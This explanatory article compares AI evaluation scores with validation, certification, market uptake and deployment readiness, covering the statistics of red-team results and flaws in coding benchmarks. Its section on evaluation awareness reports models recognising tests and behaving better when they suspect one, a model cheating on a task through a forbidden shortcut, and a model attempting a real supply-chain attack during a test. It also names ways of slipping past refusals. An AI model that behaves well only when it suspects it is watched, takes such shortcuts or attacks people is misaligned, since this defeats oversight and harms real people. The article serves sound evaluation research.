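# AI evaluation scores compared with independent validation, certification, adoption and readiness for deployment

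## What kinds of evidence are offered that an AI system can be trusted?

People who buy, regulate or depend on an artificial intelligence (AI) system can rarely find out for themselves whether it is safe and fit for its job, so they rely on evidence from others. There are five main kinds. The first is a design-time evaluation score, which the developer reports after testing the system before release. The second is independent validation, in which an outside body with no stake in the result checks whether the system does what the developer claims. The third is a certificate, which a certifier issues against a published standard. The fourth is market uptake, the number of people or organisations that already use or buy the system, which the vendor cites. The fifth is production readiness, for which the organisation that wants to use the system can gather evidence that it runs acceptably in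 that organisation's own setting, with its own staff and procedures.

An invented case helps to keep the five apart. A vendor offers a county benefits office an AI assistant that would answer claimants' questions. The vendor, the office and all the figures are made up. The vendor's file holds four things:

- a report on 520 test prompts, none of which drew a harmful answer from the assistant
- a certificate for the vendor's management system
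- a statement that the vendor has 400 customers
- an outside evaluation of the previous version of the assistant

The file has no record of anyone trying the assistant on the county's own rules or with the county's own staff.

### Who does the checking

Most of the vocabulary for sorting this evidence is older than modern AI. It comes from conformity assessment, the field that tests and certifies things like electrical goods and children's products. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish jointly, defines the term as a demonstration that a product, process, person, organisation or claim meets specified requirements. A specified requirement is a stated need or expectation.

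This definition does not require an outside assessor, so a company's own declaration can count. It also leaves open whether the requirements are the right ones. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a coffee pot. A standard that covers the cord but not the heating element cannot show a buyer that the pot is electrically safe, however carefully the laboratory applies it.

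Who assesses a system matters as much as what they assess. ISO/IEC distinguishes three parties. The first party provides the object being assessed, or is that object, and includes the object's designers, owners, investors and advertisers. A second party has a user's interest in the object. Second parties include buyers and the regulators who enforce consumer protection law, because those regulators represent users. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object. In the benefits case, the vendor is the first party, the county office is a second party, and a laboratory that neither sells the assistant nor intends to use it would be a third party.

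Under the ISO/IEC rule, an outside consultant who acts on the provider's behalf and under its control is doing first-party work, not third-party assessment. The distinction matters for AI because developers use outside testers for different jobs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, describes three: confirming the developer's own assessments, testing the model by methods the testers choose, and lending the developer expertise or extra hands. A firm that only lends extra hands may well be working under the developer's control, in which case its results count as first-party evidence, even if the vendor labels them "external".

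ISO/IEC also distinguishes independence, which is freedom from another party's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. An independent evaluator can still lack impartiality, for instance if it hopes for more business from the same client.

### Testing, verification and validation

NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) uses "evaluation" as the broad term for finding out how far something meets a set of criteria. Testing is one form of evaluation, in which a fixed, repeatable procedure measures defined characteristics. Scoring a system on how many questions it answers correctly in a fixed dataset is a test. A test produces a measurement but, as Carnahan and Phelps point out, no statement that the object has met its requirements. Someone must then decide whether the result is good enough for a particular use.

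Verification and validation are both kinds of evaluation. Following the quality-management standard ISO 9000, NIST defines verification as confirming that the developer built what the specification called for, and validation as confirming that the result meets the requirements of a particular intended use. Suppose the specification for the benefits assistant says that it must reply in plain English within five seconds. Showing that it does so is verification, while showing that it gives claimants correct answers about this county's housing support is validation, which nobody can do without knowing the county's rules. According to NIST, validation requires knowledge of the use case, its context and the needs of the organisation concerned, but verification can be done without it.

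The terms "verification" and "validation" have no single agreed meaning. ISO/IEC distinguishes them by time as well as by purpose. Verification confirms that a claim about past events or existing results is true, and validation confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI developers, uses "verification" in much the same way, to mean confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a claim about how much computing power was used to train a model. A vendor that calls a system "verified" may therefore mean either that it matches its specification or that somebody has confirmed one claim about it.

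Official guidance on AI testing is still in draft. NIST's proposed standard was only a draft outline at the end of July 2026. A week later, NIST published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method for organisations to build assessments around their own goals. The first item on which it asked for comments was the definition of testing, evaluation, validation and verification. A buyer who sees one of these terms in a document should therefore ask what the writer meant by it.

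The ISO 9000 sense of validation is the useful one for a buyer because it ties the check to a specific use. Independent validation also requires that the checker have no stake in the result. If the county office tries the assistant on its own cases, it is validating the system, but not independently. A laboratory that tests the underlying model's knowledge of chemistry may be independent, but its test does not validate the assistant for benefits work.

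### Declarations, certificates and accreditation

After the tests and audits, someone may issue a formal statement that the object meets its requirements. ISO/IEC calls this attestation. It is called a declaration when the first party issues it and certification when a third party does, but there is no standard word for a buyer's own attestation. An attestation is not, by itself, a contractual or legal guarantee.

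A certificate's scope, the range of things it covers, depends heavily on the type of certificate. Carnahan and Phelps distinguish product certification from management-system certification. A management system is the way an organisation runs the connected parts of its business to reach its objectives. A certifier first assesses the documented policies and procedures, then how the organisation carries them out. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard for organisations that develop or use AI. The certificate in the benefits file is also of this type, so it covers the vendor and how the vendor works, not the assistant's answers.

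Accreditation, one level higher, is a third party's formal recognition that a certifier, laboratory or inspection body is competent to do specific tasks. It does not directly assess any product. The levels do not continue indefinitely. Carnahan and Phelps note that accreditation bodies attest to their own compliance with the standard that governs them, and that in some systems their peers assess them too.

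In a set of NIST slides titled *Self Declaration and Attestation*, Merkel (2021) reduces the subject to four questions: How should the thing perform? How do we know that it performs? Who says so? And what about next week? The last question concerns surveillance, the repeated checking that keeps an attestation valid, which is pressing for software that its maker can change overnight.

### Model, system and organisation

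The word "AI" in a test report or certificate can refer to several things, including a model, which is the trained network, and a system, which is the model together with its instructions, tools, safeguards, users and operators. One model can be used in many systems, and one brand name can cover many models. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report flaws in AI, uses Anthropic's Claude as an example. Claude comes in several model families, versions and modes, and people reach it through a website, through a programming interface or inside another company's product. A developer who wants to fix a reported flaw needs to know which of these the reporter was using, and a buyer reading a test result needs the same details about what was tested.

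The difference between a model and a system matters in practice because no single party sees the whole system. NIST observes that a model's developer knows the model well but is unlikely to know how resellers and end users will use it, while end users know the job but lack the technical insight. A component that does well in one evaluation may do worse when people interact with it differently.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes outputs from outcomes. Outputs are what a model or system produces under controlled conditions, such as benchmark scores or the rate at which it refuses dangerous requests. Outcomes are the effects on people and institutions once the system is in use. The benefits assistant could refuse every harmful prompt and still explain a deadline so badly that claimants don't get money they are owed.

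Evidence can also be about the organisation behind the system. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about the whole after examining only one part. They worry mainly that people will take good tests of a model as proof that the company is safe, when a thief might still be able to steal its customers' data and its managers might still overrule their safety staff. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and take good evidence about the company as proof that the model is safe, and the management-system certificate in the benefits file could lead readers to do this.

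### The five kinds side by side

| Kind of evidence | Who produces it | When | What it examines | Against what criterion | What claim it can bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design-time evaluation score | Usually the developer, or a firm working for it | Before the system is in use | Usually the model, sometimes the system | The test's own questions and scoring rule | This version got this result on this test, under these conditions |
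| Independent validation | A third party with no stake in the result | Before or after release | A stated version of a model or system | The developer's claims for an intended use | The claims held up for that version and use, as far as the evaluator could see |
| Certification | A third-party certifier, which may be accredited | After an audit or tests, with later checks in many schemes | A product, a process or an organisation | A named standard, within a stated scope | The object met that standard, within that scope, when the certifier looked |
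| Market uptake | Buyers and users, though the vendor usually does the counting | After release | Nothing directly; it is a count of choices | None | This many people or organisations use or buy the system |
| Production readiness | The organisation that will run the system, often with the vendor's help | Before it goes live, and again after important changes | The whole system in its setting, including staff and procedures | That organisation's own requirements and limits | This system can run acceptably here, for this job |

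The rows simplify what happens in practice, particularly for scores, which developers produce in quite different ways. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced a draft guide open for comment until March 2026, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation as only beginning to emerge. Two vendors' scores may therefore not be comparable even if they have the same name.

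Market uptake differs from the other kinds of evidence because nobody has to examine anything to produce it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that user engagement, a closely related measure, tracks attention and revenue and was never a good proxy for benefit to users. A customer count records decisions that people made, some perhaps after careful checks, but it does not show which ones were.

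Production readiness is the only row in which the criterion comes from the job the buyer needs done. It is also the closest to the approach in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Under the framework, a decision to deploy should rest on an assessment of the risks, costs and benefits in context.

### Why no kind implies another

The kinds of evidence differ in what they assess, the standard they use and when they are gathered, so a system can do well on one and do badly or have no result on the others. A research prototype can get the top score on a benchmark without having a certificate or any users. A company can earn a management-system certificate before anyone outside it has evaluated its newest product. An assistant may be popular because it is cheap or bundled with other office software. Showing that a system is ready for use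 in one place also does not establish that it is ready in another. A county that ran a careful trial of an obscure, uncertified assistant might have good grounds to use it, but another county with different rules and fewer staff would still have to run its own trial.

In a related finding on certification, Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten instruments for governing AI, including ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's framework and the European Union's AI Act, and found that none requires evidence of benefit to the people a system serves. By their account, a system could satisfy all three of these and be of no measurable use to anyone. Their ratings should be treated with some caution because they are the researchers' own judgements from published documents, and the paper argues for a new kind of certification to fill the gap it finds. The central observation doesn't depend on the ratings, though,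 since there is no reason for an instrument written to manage risk to require proof of benefit.

These kinds of evidence are still related. A good test score may well raise the odds that a system will do well in use, but evidence is needed to show by how much, and somebody has to check that the test matches the use. The version on sale has to be the one the developer tested, and the test prompts have to resemble real users' questions. A certificate helps only as far as its scope covers the product or process that matters to the buyer. Other customers' adoption is informative if they use the system for a similar job and would notice its mistakes. An outside evaluation also needs to be recent. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model, the software around it or the way people use it can make an accurate audit finding misleading within days or weeks.

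Most of these links are missing or unstated in the benefits file. The outside evaluation covered the previous version, and the vendor does not say what has changed since. The 520 prompts tested for harmful answers, so the results do not show whether the assistant gets a claimant's entitlement right. Nothing in the file shows whether any of the 400 customers is a benefits office.

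## What can an evaluation score prove?

The vendor in the benefits case reports that none of 520 test prompts drew a harmful answer from its assistant. The county wants to know how the assistant will treat claimants once it is running. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) sets out three conditions for inferring how a system will behave in use from red-teaming, which is testing in which people or programs try to provoke bad behaviour. The test must include enough trials to separate a real difference from luck. Its inputs must resemble those the system will receive in use. Good behaviour must also generalise beyond the test items, so that a pass reflects a property of the system rather than only an ability to pass that test.

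A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. Kaur, a researcher at APIsec Research Labs, argues that safety benchmarks support some claims and not others, and rejects the view that they are close to worthless. According to Kaur, a developer can calculate before running a test which claims the number of trials is large enough to support.

### How far a clean result should move the odds

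Suppose the county is weighing two hypotheses. If the assistant is unsafe, each prompt has a probability p_u of drawing a harmful answer. If it is acceptable, that probability is the smaller number p_s. The vendor runs n prompts, and each is an independent trial. An unsafe assistant gets through one prompt cleanly with probability 1 − p_u, and through all n with probability (1 − p_u)^n. For an acceptable assistant the figure is (1 − p_s)^n. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio of a clean result:

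likelihood ratio = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

The county should multiply its odds that the assistant is unsafe by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 reduces them to a tenth.

If the harm rate is instead 1 in 1,000 for the unsafe assistant and 1 in 2,000 for the acceptable one, the likelihood ratio after 520 prompts with no harmful response is (0.999 / 0.9995)^520, or about 0.77. A county that began with a 50% chance that the assistant is unsafe would end at about 44%, so the test would provide almost no evidence.

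At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, 520 prompts should produce 0.52 harmful answers on average, and at 1 in 2,000 they should produce 0.26. An assistant with either rate would probably produce none, so seeing no failures hardly helps tell the two apart. For small rates, the probability of no failures at the higher rate divided by the probability at the lower rate is close to e^−d, where d is the difference between the two expected counts. For a result of no failures to change the odds tenfold, the expected counts must differ by about 2.3.

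A tenfold update takes fewer clean prompts when the harm is more common. If the rates being compared are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, 458 clean prompts are enough, so the vendor's 520 would be more than sufficient. The table gives Kaur's figures for other suspected rates, each compared with a rate half as high.

| Suspected harm rate | Chance that 520 prompts all come back clean at that rate | Clean prompts needed to halve the odds | For a tenfold cut | For a hundredfold cut |
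|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Kaur compares each rate with half that rate because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. The 520 prompts are weak evidence even under a more favorable comparison. If the rival hypothesis is an assistant that never does harm, the ratio for a suspected rate of 1 in 1,000 is still only 0.59.

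How large a cut to ask for depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Kaur's example, a regulator starts at even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. That regulator needs the hundredfold cut in the last column, which is easy to achieve for a 1-in-100 harm but takes a very large project for a 1-in-10,000 one.

Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that one result can change belief under a fixed testing budget. If testing is limited to 100,000 independent prompts, a result with no failures cannot halve the odds that a model produces a harm rarer than about 1 in 72,000. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare, because the true rates are contested and mostly unmeasured. If a developer suspects that a danger is that rare, the honest course is to look for another kind of evidence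 instead of enlarging the benchmark further.

### When one failure outweighs a clean sheet

If the vendor had seen exactly one harmful answer in its 520 prompts, the likelihood ratio would be (p_u / p_s) × [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^(n − 1). With failure rates of 1 in 1,000 for an unsafe assistant and 1 in 2,000 for a safe one, that single failure would raise the odds that the assistant is unsafe by a factor of 1.54, while seeing no harmful answers lowers them by a factor of only 1.3.

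For a test of this size, no failures and a single failure are equally strong evidence when the suspected harm rate is about 1 in 750. If the suspected rate is lower, the single failure is stronger evidence, and the gap widens quickly. At 1 in 10,000, a test with no failures barely changes the odds, but one failure nearly doubles them. The rate at which the two results are equally strong falls in proportion as the test gets larger, to about 1 in 144,000 for 100,000 prompts.

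A result with no failures is stronger evidence when the harm is more common. In Kaur's comparison, a single failure also favours the safer hypothesis, rather than the more harmful one, once the higher of the two rates exceeds about 1 in 375. For example, an assistant that does harm once in 100 prompts should fail about five times in 520, and one that does harm once in 200 should fail two or three times. Seeing only one failure therefore favours the lower rate by a factor of nearly 7, and seeing none favours it by a factor of nearly 14.

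A failure that testers can reproduce shows that the system can produce the harmful output, however rarely. If the testing procedure gives a false alarm one time in 20, a reproduced failure makes the odds that the system has this capability 20 times higher. Passing any feasible number of prompts lowers those odds only slightly, because a system with the capability would also pass nearly every prompt.

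Skilled attackers can produce stronger evidence with fewer attempts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an expert campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold, about as much as they would after 4,400 clean prompts for a 1-in-1,000 harm. But if the campaign would also break an acceptable model 85% of the time, its failure cuts the odds by only a third. The attack success rate that developers often report does not distinguish these cases. To weigh a failed attack, a reader needs to know how often the same procedure succeeds against a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur finds that developers almost never report this.

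### The rule of three

A clean result does put a ceiling on the harm rate. The usual calculation looks for the highest rate p that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no failures in n trials:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur traces it to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in a medical journal.

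For 520 prompts, the approximate bound 3/n is 0.58%, and the exact equation gives 0.57%. If the county's assistant handles 10,000 conversations a day, each with one chance of a harmful answer, the vendor's result is compatible with up to 58 harmful answers a day, though the true number may well be zero. The 95% describes the method, not the assistant. Any system with a harm rate above the bound would show at least one failure in at least 95% of such tests. "No harmful outputs observed" and "fewer than about 1 in 174, with 95% confidence" describe the same result, but the second is much harder to misread.

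Both the bound and the likelihood ratio assume that the 520 prompts are independent trials. Often they aren't, because test writers tend to produce prompts from a few templates and then paraphrase them, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a family of related prompts and ρ is the correlation within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. As a rough guide, the bound then rises from 0.6% to about 2%.

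The unit of counting matters for the same reason. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, adjusting each based on the last answer, has run one campaign and should count it as one trial. Kaur also cites Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, which gave four flagged prompts out of 328, although the company had sampled five responses to each prompt. Readers can tell from the report what share of prompts had a flagged response, but not what share of responses were harmful, which is what users would experience.

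### Whether the test resembles real use

The figure of 58 harmful answers a day also depends on claimants asking the kinds of questions the vendor tested, and they probably won't. A test puts an upper limit on the harm rate only for questions like the ones it includes. If it includes none about backdated payments, an assistant could answer any number of test questions without harm and still fail every question about backdated payments.

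Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a scale of textual similarity, prompts within the benchmarks scored about 0.18 against one another and under 0.06 against the real queries. This shows that the benchmarks do not represent ordinary chatbot use. They may still resemble real attackers' requests, as their designers intended, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

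Developers often make their tests unrepresentative on purpose. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes prompts that testers write by hand or select because they are likely to cause failures. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the failure rate on such a test is not an estimate of the failure rate in use, which could as easily be higher as lower.

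A test's results can fail to generalise even when its subject matter matches real use. A model may have learned to refuse particular wordings but not to avoid the harm behind them. Kaur cites published attacks that get past refusals by putting the request in the past tense, translating it, encoding it or wrapping it in role-play. A vendor could check for this with little effort by reporting results on reworded items and on kinds of attack that the developer had not trained against. The file in the benefits case includes neither set of results.

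### Whether the test measures what its name suggests

A separate problem is that somebody had to decide what would count as "harmful" in the vendor's report. Construct validity is how well a test measures the quality it is named after. The idea comes from psychological testing, where qualities such as personality cannot be observed directly.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. It divides each benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics test, the phenomenon is reasoning in several steps, the task is answering school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one. A high score supports a claim about reasoning only if the task tests that reasoning and the metric measures success at the task.

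The reviewers found weaknesses almost everywhere. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, including definitions of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when they compared results, so in most of them a reader cannot tell whether a higher score reflects a real difference or chance. Just over half offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what they claimed.

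Many benchmarks borrow questions from existing exams, including mathematics papers that candidates sit without a calculator. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good result does not predict how well a model will handle awkward numbers. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a set format, so a model's answer can be marked wrong for its formatting even when the content is correct.

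The review covers papers from 2018 to 2024, so it doesn't describe the newest tests or the private ones that developers run. When two reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the pattern is broad enough that a buyer should not take a benchmark's title as a description of what it measures. It would help the county to know which mistakes lower an assistant's score. Whatever its title, a benchmark doesn't measure benefits work if sending a claimant to the wrong form doesn't lower the score.

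### Weighted totals and ratings of documents

Over 60% of the benchmarks in the review measure something made of several parts, and many buyers' scorecards do too. Adding the parts into one number can hide a failure on the part that matters most. Here are two invented assistants, marked out of 100 on four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful requests | 35% | 100 | 85 |
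| Replies in plain English | 25% | 96 | 80 |
| Replies within five seconds | 20% | 95 | 80 |
| Gets entitlements right | 20% | 40 | 90 |
| Weighted total | | 86 | 84 |

Assistant A scores highest, although it gets most entitlement questions wrong. With these weights, it would score 78 even if it got them all wrong. The weighting lets speed make up for wrong answers, which no claimant would accept. A minimum mark of 80 on every criterion would rule out Assistant A.

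Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts separately, though they accept that combining several measures of the same thing can help when no single measure is good enough. Kaur points out that rescoring or aggregating results cannot, mathematically, add to the evidence in the raw results and may lose some of it.

Scores for design documents also don't show whether a system will work as planned. Suppose the county gives a vendor's plan nine out of ten for human oversight because it promises that staff will review every uncertain answer. The rating shows that the plan is well written, but not that the assistant can recognise its own uncertainty or that staff will have time to read what it flags. Papakonstantinou and colleagues quote the philosopher Stefan Buijsman to make the same point about evidence of process in general, which covers the steps people took but not the results.

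A vendor's plan is weak evidence that its oversight will work, because a vendor whose oversight will fail can write a plan almost as good, which puts the likelihood ratio close to 1. Testing a running system is more informative because bad oversight may fail the test. The plan is still worth reading, mostly for what it leaves out. If it gives claimants no way to reach a person, the county can learn of this important omission before anyone builds the system.

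### Evaluation awareness

The calculations so far assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use. But models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, and some then behave differently.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models. In 96% of runs, the model considered whether it was being evaluated. AISI published its results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), and the 96% figure appears in a Chinese news report on them, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The figure does not measure how often the model believed it was being evaluated or acted on that belief.

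Anthropic's system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a model, gives a figure more closely tied to behaviour. cheema (2026) quotes it in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic used interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, on transcripts from its automated behaviour audits. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge connected the model's internal sense of being tested to a concrete choice it made. The figures for three earlier Claude models were 36%, 35% and 32%. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed those choices, or in which direction, which a reader would need to know to correct the safety results.

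Other developers' models can also detect evaluations. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's system card, which reports increased signs that GPT-6.2 Astra knew it was being evaluated. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can tell when they are being evaluated.

Most tests are easy to spot. Williams and colleagues had the older GPT-5.2 read records of its own work and say which came from tests. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from every group of standard tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It could recognize the tests from obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Without being asked, it mentioned the possibility of an alignment test far less often, in 27% of records from tests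 designed to catch scheming and in almost no real conversations.

How models act when they recognise a test is less settled. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a presentation on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, reports an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed some internal features linked to a sense of fakeness, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. Its good behaviour in testing therefore seems to have depended partly on suspecting a test.

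A more recent experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The previous version, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and covered only one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

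In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose moved results substantially in one direction, and telling it a wrong purpose moved them in the other. Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that tests can systematically underestimate risk when models detect them. On Hsu and Arnesen's evidence, tests can also overstate risk, and nobody can assume the direction of the error in advance.

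Evaluation awareness undermines the requirement that test inputs resemble real use, because any sign that the model is being tested is part of the input. A vendor could copy the county's questions word for word and still have an unrealistic test if something in the set-up gives it away. Evaluation awareness undermines generalisation more directly, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test can get the same score as one that also behaves well in real use.

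More prompts do not help with this. Suppose an unsafe model has a 50% chance of recognising the test and behaving perfectly throughout. It then has at least a 50% chance of passing every prompt, however long the test is, so the likelihood ratio can never fall below 0.5, and even a million clean prompts could at most halve the odds that the model is unsafe. Kaur makes the general point that if a model adopts a single strategy on recognising a test, all its answers together carry no more information than that strategy does.

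When a model suspects it is being tested, a failure loses less of its value as evidence than a pass does. During one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack against real people who had nothing to do with the test. In such an attack, an attacker slips malicious code into software that others rely on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

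### What scores are still good for

Testing is still good for finding common failures, and Kaur considers it an overcorrection to call benchmarks worthless. If an assistant gives a wrong deadline one time in 20, about 60 suitable prompts have a 95% chance of catching it. Running them takes an afternoon, and the developer can fix the fault before any claimant encounters it. Evaluation awareness also matters less here, at least for plain errors, because a model without accurate information about the county's rules cannot get them right just by detecting signs of a test.

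The other main use of evaluation scores is comparing versions. If a developer runs the old and new versions on the same prompts with the same scoring rule, many of the test's faults affect both scores and partly cancel out. A sudden rise in failures after an update is a good reason to hold the update back, even if neither score predicts how often the system will fail in use.

Detecting a fall in the harm rate takes more prompts than people tend to expect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%, a developer needs about 3,700 prompts for each version. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 23%, so the test would usually miss the improvement. Four of the eight test suites Kaur examined were large enough to detect a fall from 8% to 4%.

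The cancelling also fails when one version is better than the other at recognising tests. In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.2 cheated 23 percentage points less often than Fable 5.1 without the added line and 46 points less often with it, so one sentence doubled the apparent improvement. Scores alone also cannot show why models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better when Anthropic and AISI tested them after the July incident. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about whether to credit better training or awareness of the test.

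## Do good scores carry over to real use?

A few research groups have measured the same kind of AI system both on a standard test and in conditions closer to real work. Some of the clearest results come from software, because programmers already have a routine for deciding whether work is good enough to use. Health also has good evidence, because researchers there are used to running randomised trials.

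### How SWE-bench Verified scores an answer

In 2024 and 2025, developers who released a new model usually reported its score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. Its 500 problems come from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem began as an issue, a report of a bug or missing feature, that the project's programmers have since resolved. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix.

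A program then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. One set fails on the old code and passes on code that resolves the issue. The other set passes before and after the real fix, so a failure there means the model broke something that used to work. The model gets credit for a problem only if every test passes, and its score is the share of problems it solves. A score of 60% does not necessarily mean that the model could resolve 60% of the issues in a real project.

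OpenAI created the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers remove faulty problems from an earlier version. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many of the remaining problems had bad tests, and models had seen some of the answers in training.

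To examine the tests, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), or 16% of the whole benchmark. The other 362 problems were not audited and may also have faults. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. For example, a solution to one problem could pass only if it contained a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the problem's description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

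Bad tests of this sort make scores too low, but contamination makes them too high. Contamination means that a model has seen the test's questions or answers during training. The problems come from public code that many developers also use as training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce details of the original fixes or problem texts, sometimes word for word. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned of the parameter from the project's later release notes. Bad tests and contamination therefore distorted a score of 80% in opposite directions, and nobody could say by how much.

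OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew that advice too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Even on the lower of its two counts, 27.4%, a model that passes 80.3% of the tasks must be passing broken tasks that make up nearly 8% of the whole test. Some of these passes probably happen because the tests check too little and accept an unfinished fix.

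### Whether a maintainer would accept the change

In a real project, a change that passes the tests still needs approval from a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project. The programmer submits the change as a pull request, and the maintainer decides whether to merge it into the official code. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports what happened when maintainers reviewed AI-written changes in this way.

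Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, covering 95 issues, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. METR did not tell them who or what had written each one. The AI-written changes came from GPT-5 and four versions of Claude, the latest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes. METR counted that rate as a score of 100%, so a model would score 50% if the maintainers accepted 34% of its changes.

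On that scale, the models' merge rates averaged 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how strictly they judged human work. Some of the rejected changes were only wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the issue.

The models were at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt, while a human contributor would normally get comments and try again. However, METR also made the comparison easier for them by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which the agents had not been told to write. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work, and suspects that better prompting would fix many of the complaints about quality.

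METR's results also seem to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but both may be right because they counted different things. OpenAI counted problems whose tests could reject a good answer. For METR's count of good answers that were in fact rejected, maintainers looked at 31 changes that had failed the automated tests, and they found a wrongly rejected one for only one of the 27 issues involved. A model can easily give a bad answer to a badly tested problem, and the tests are then right to reject it.

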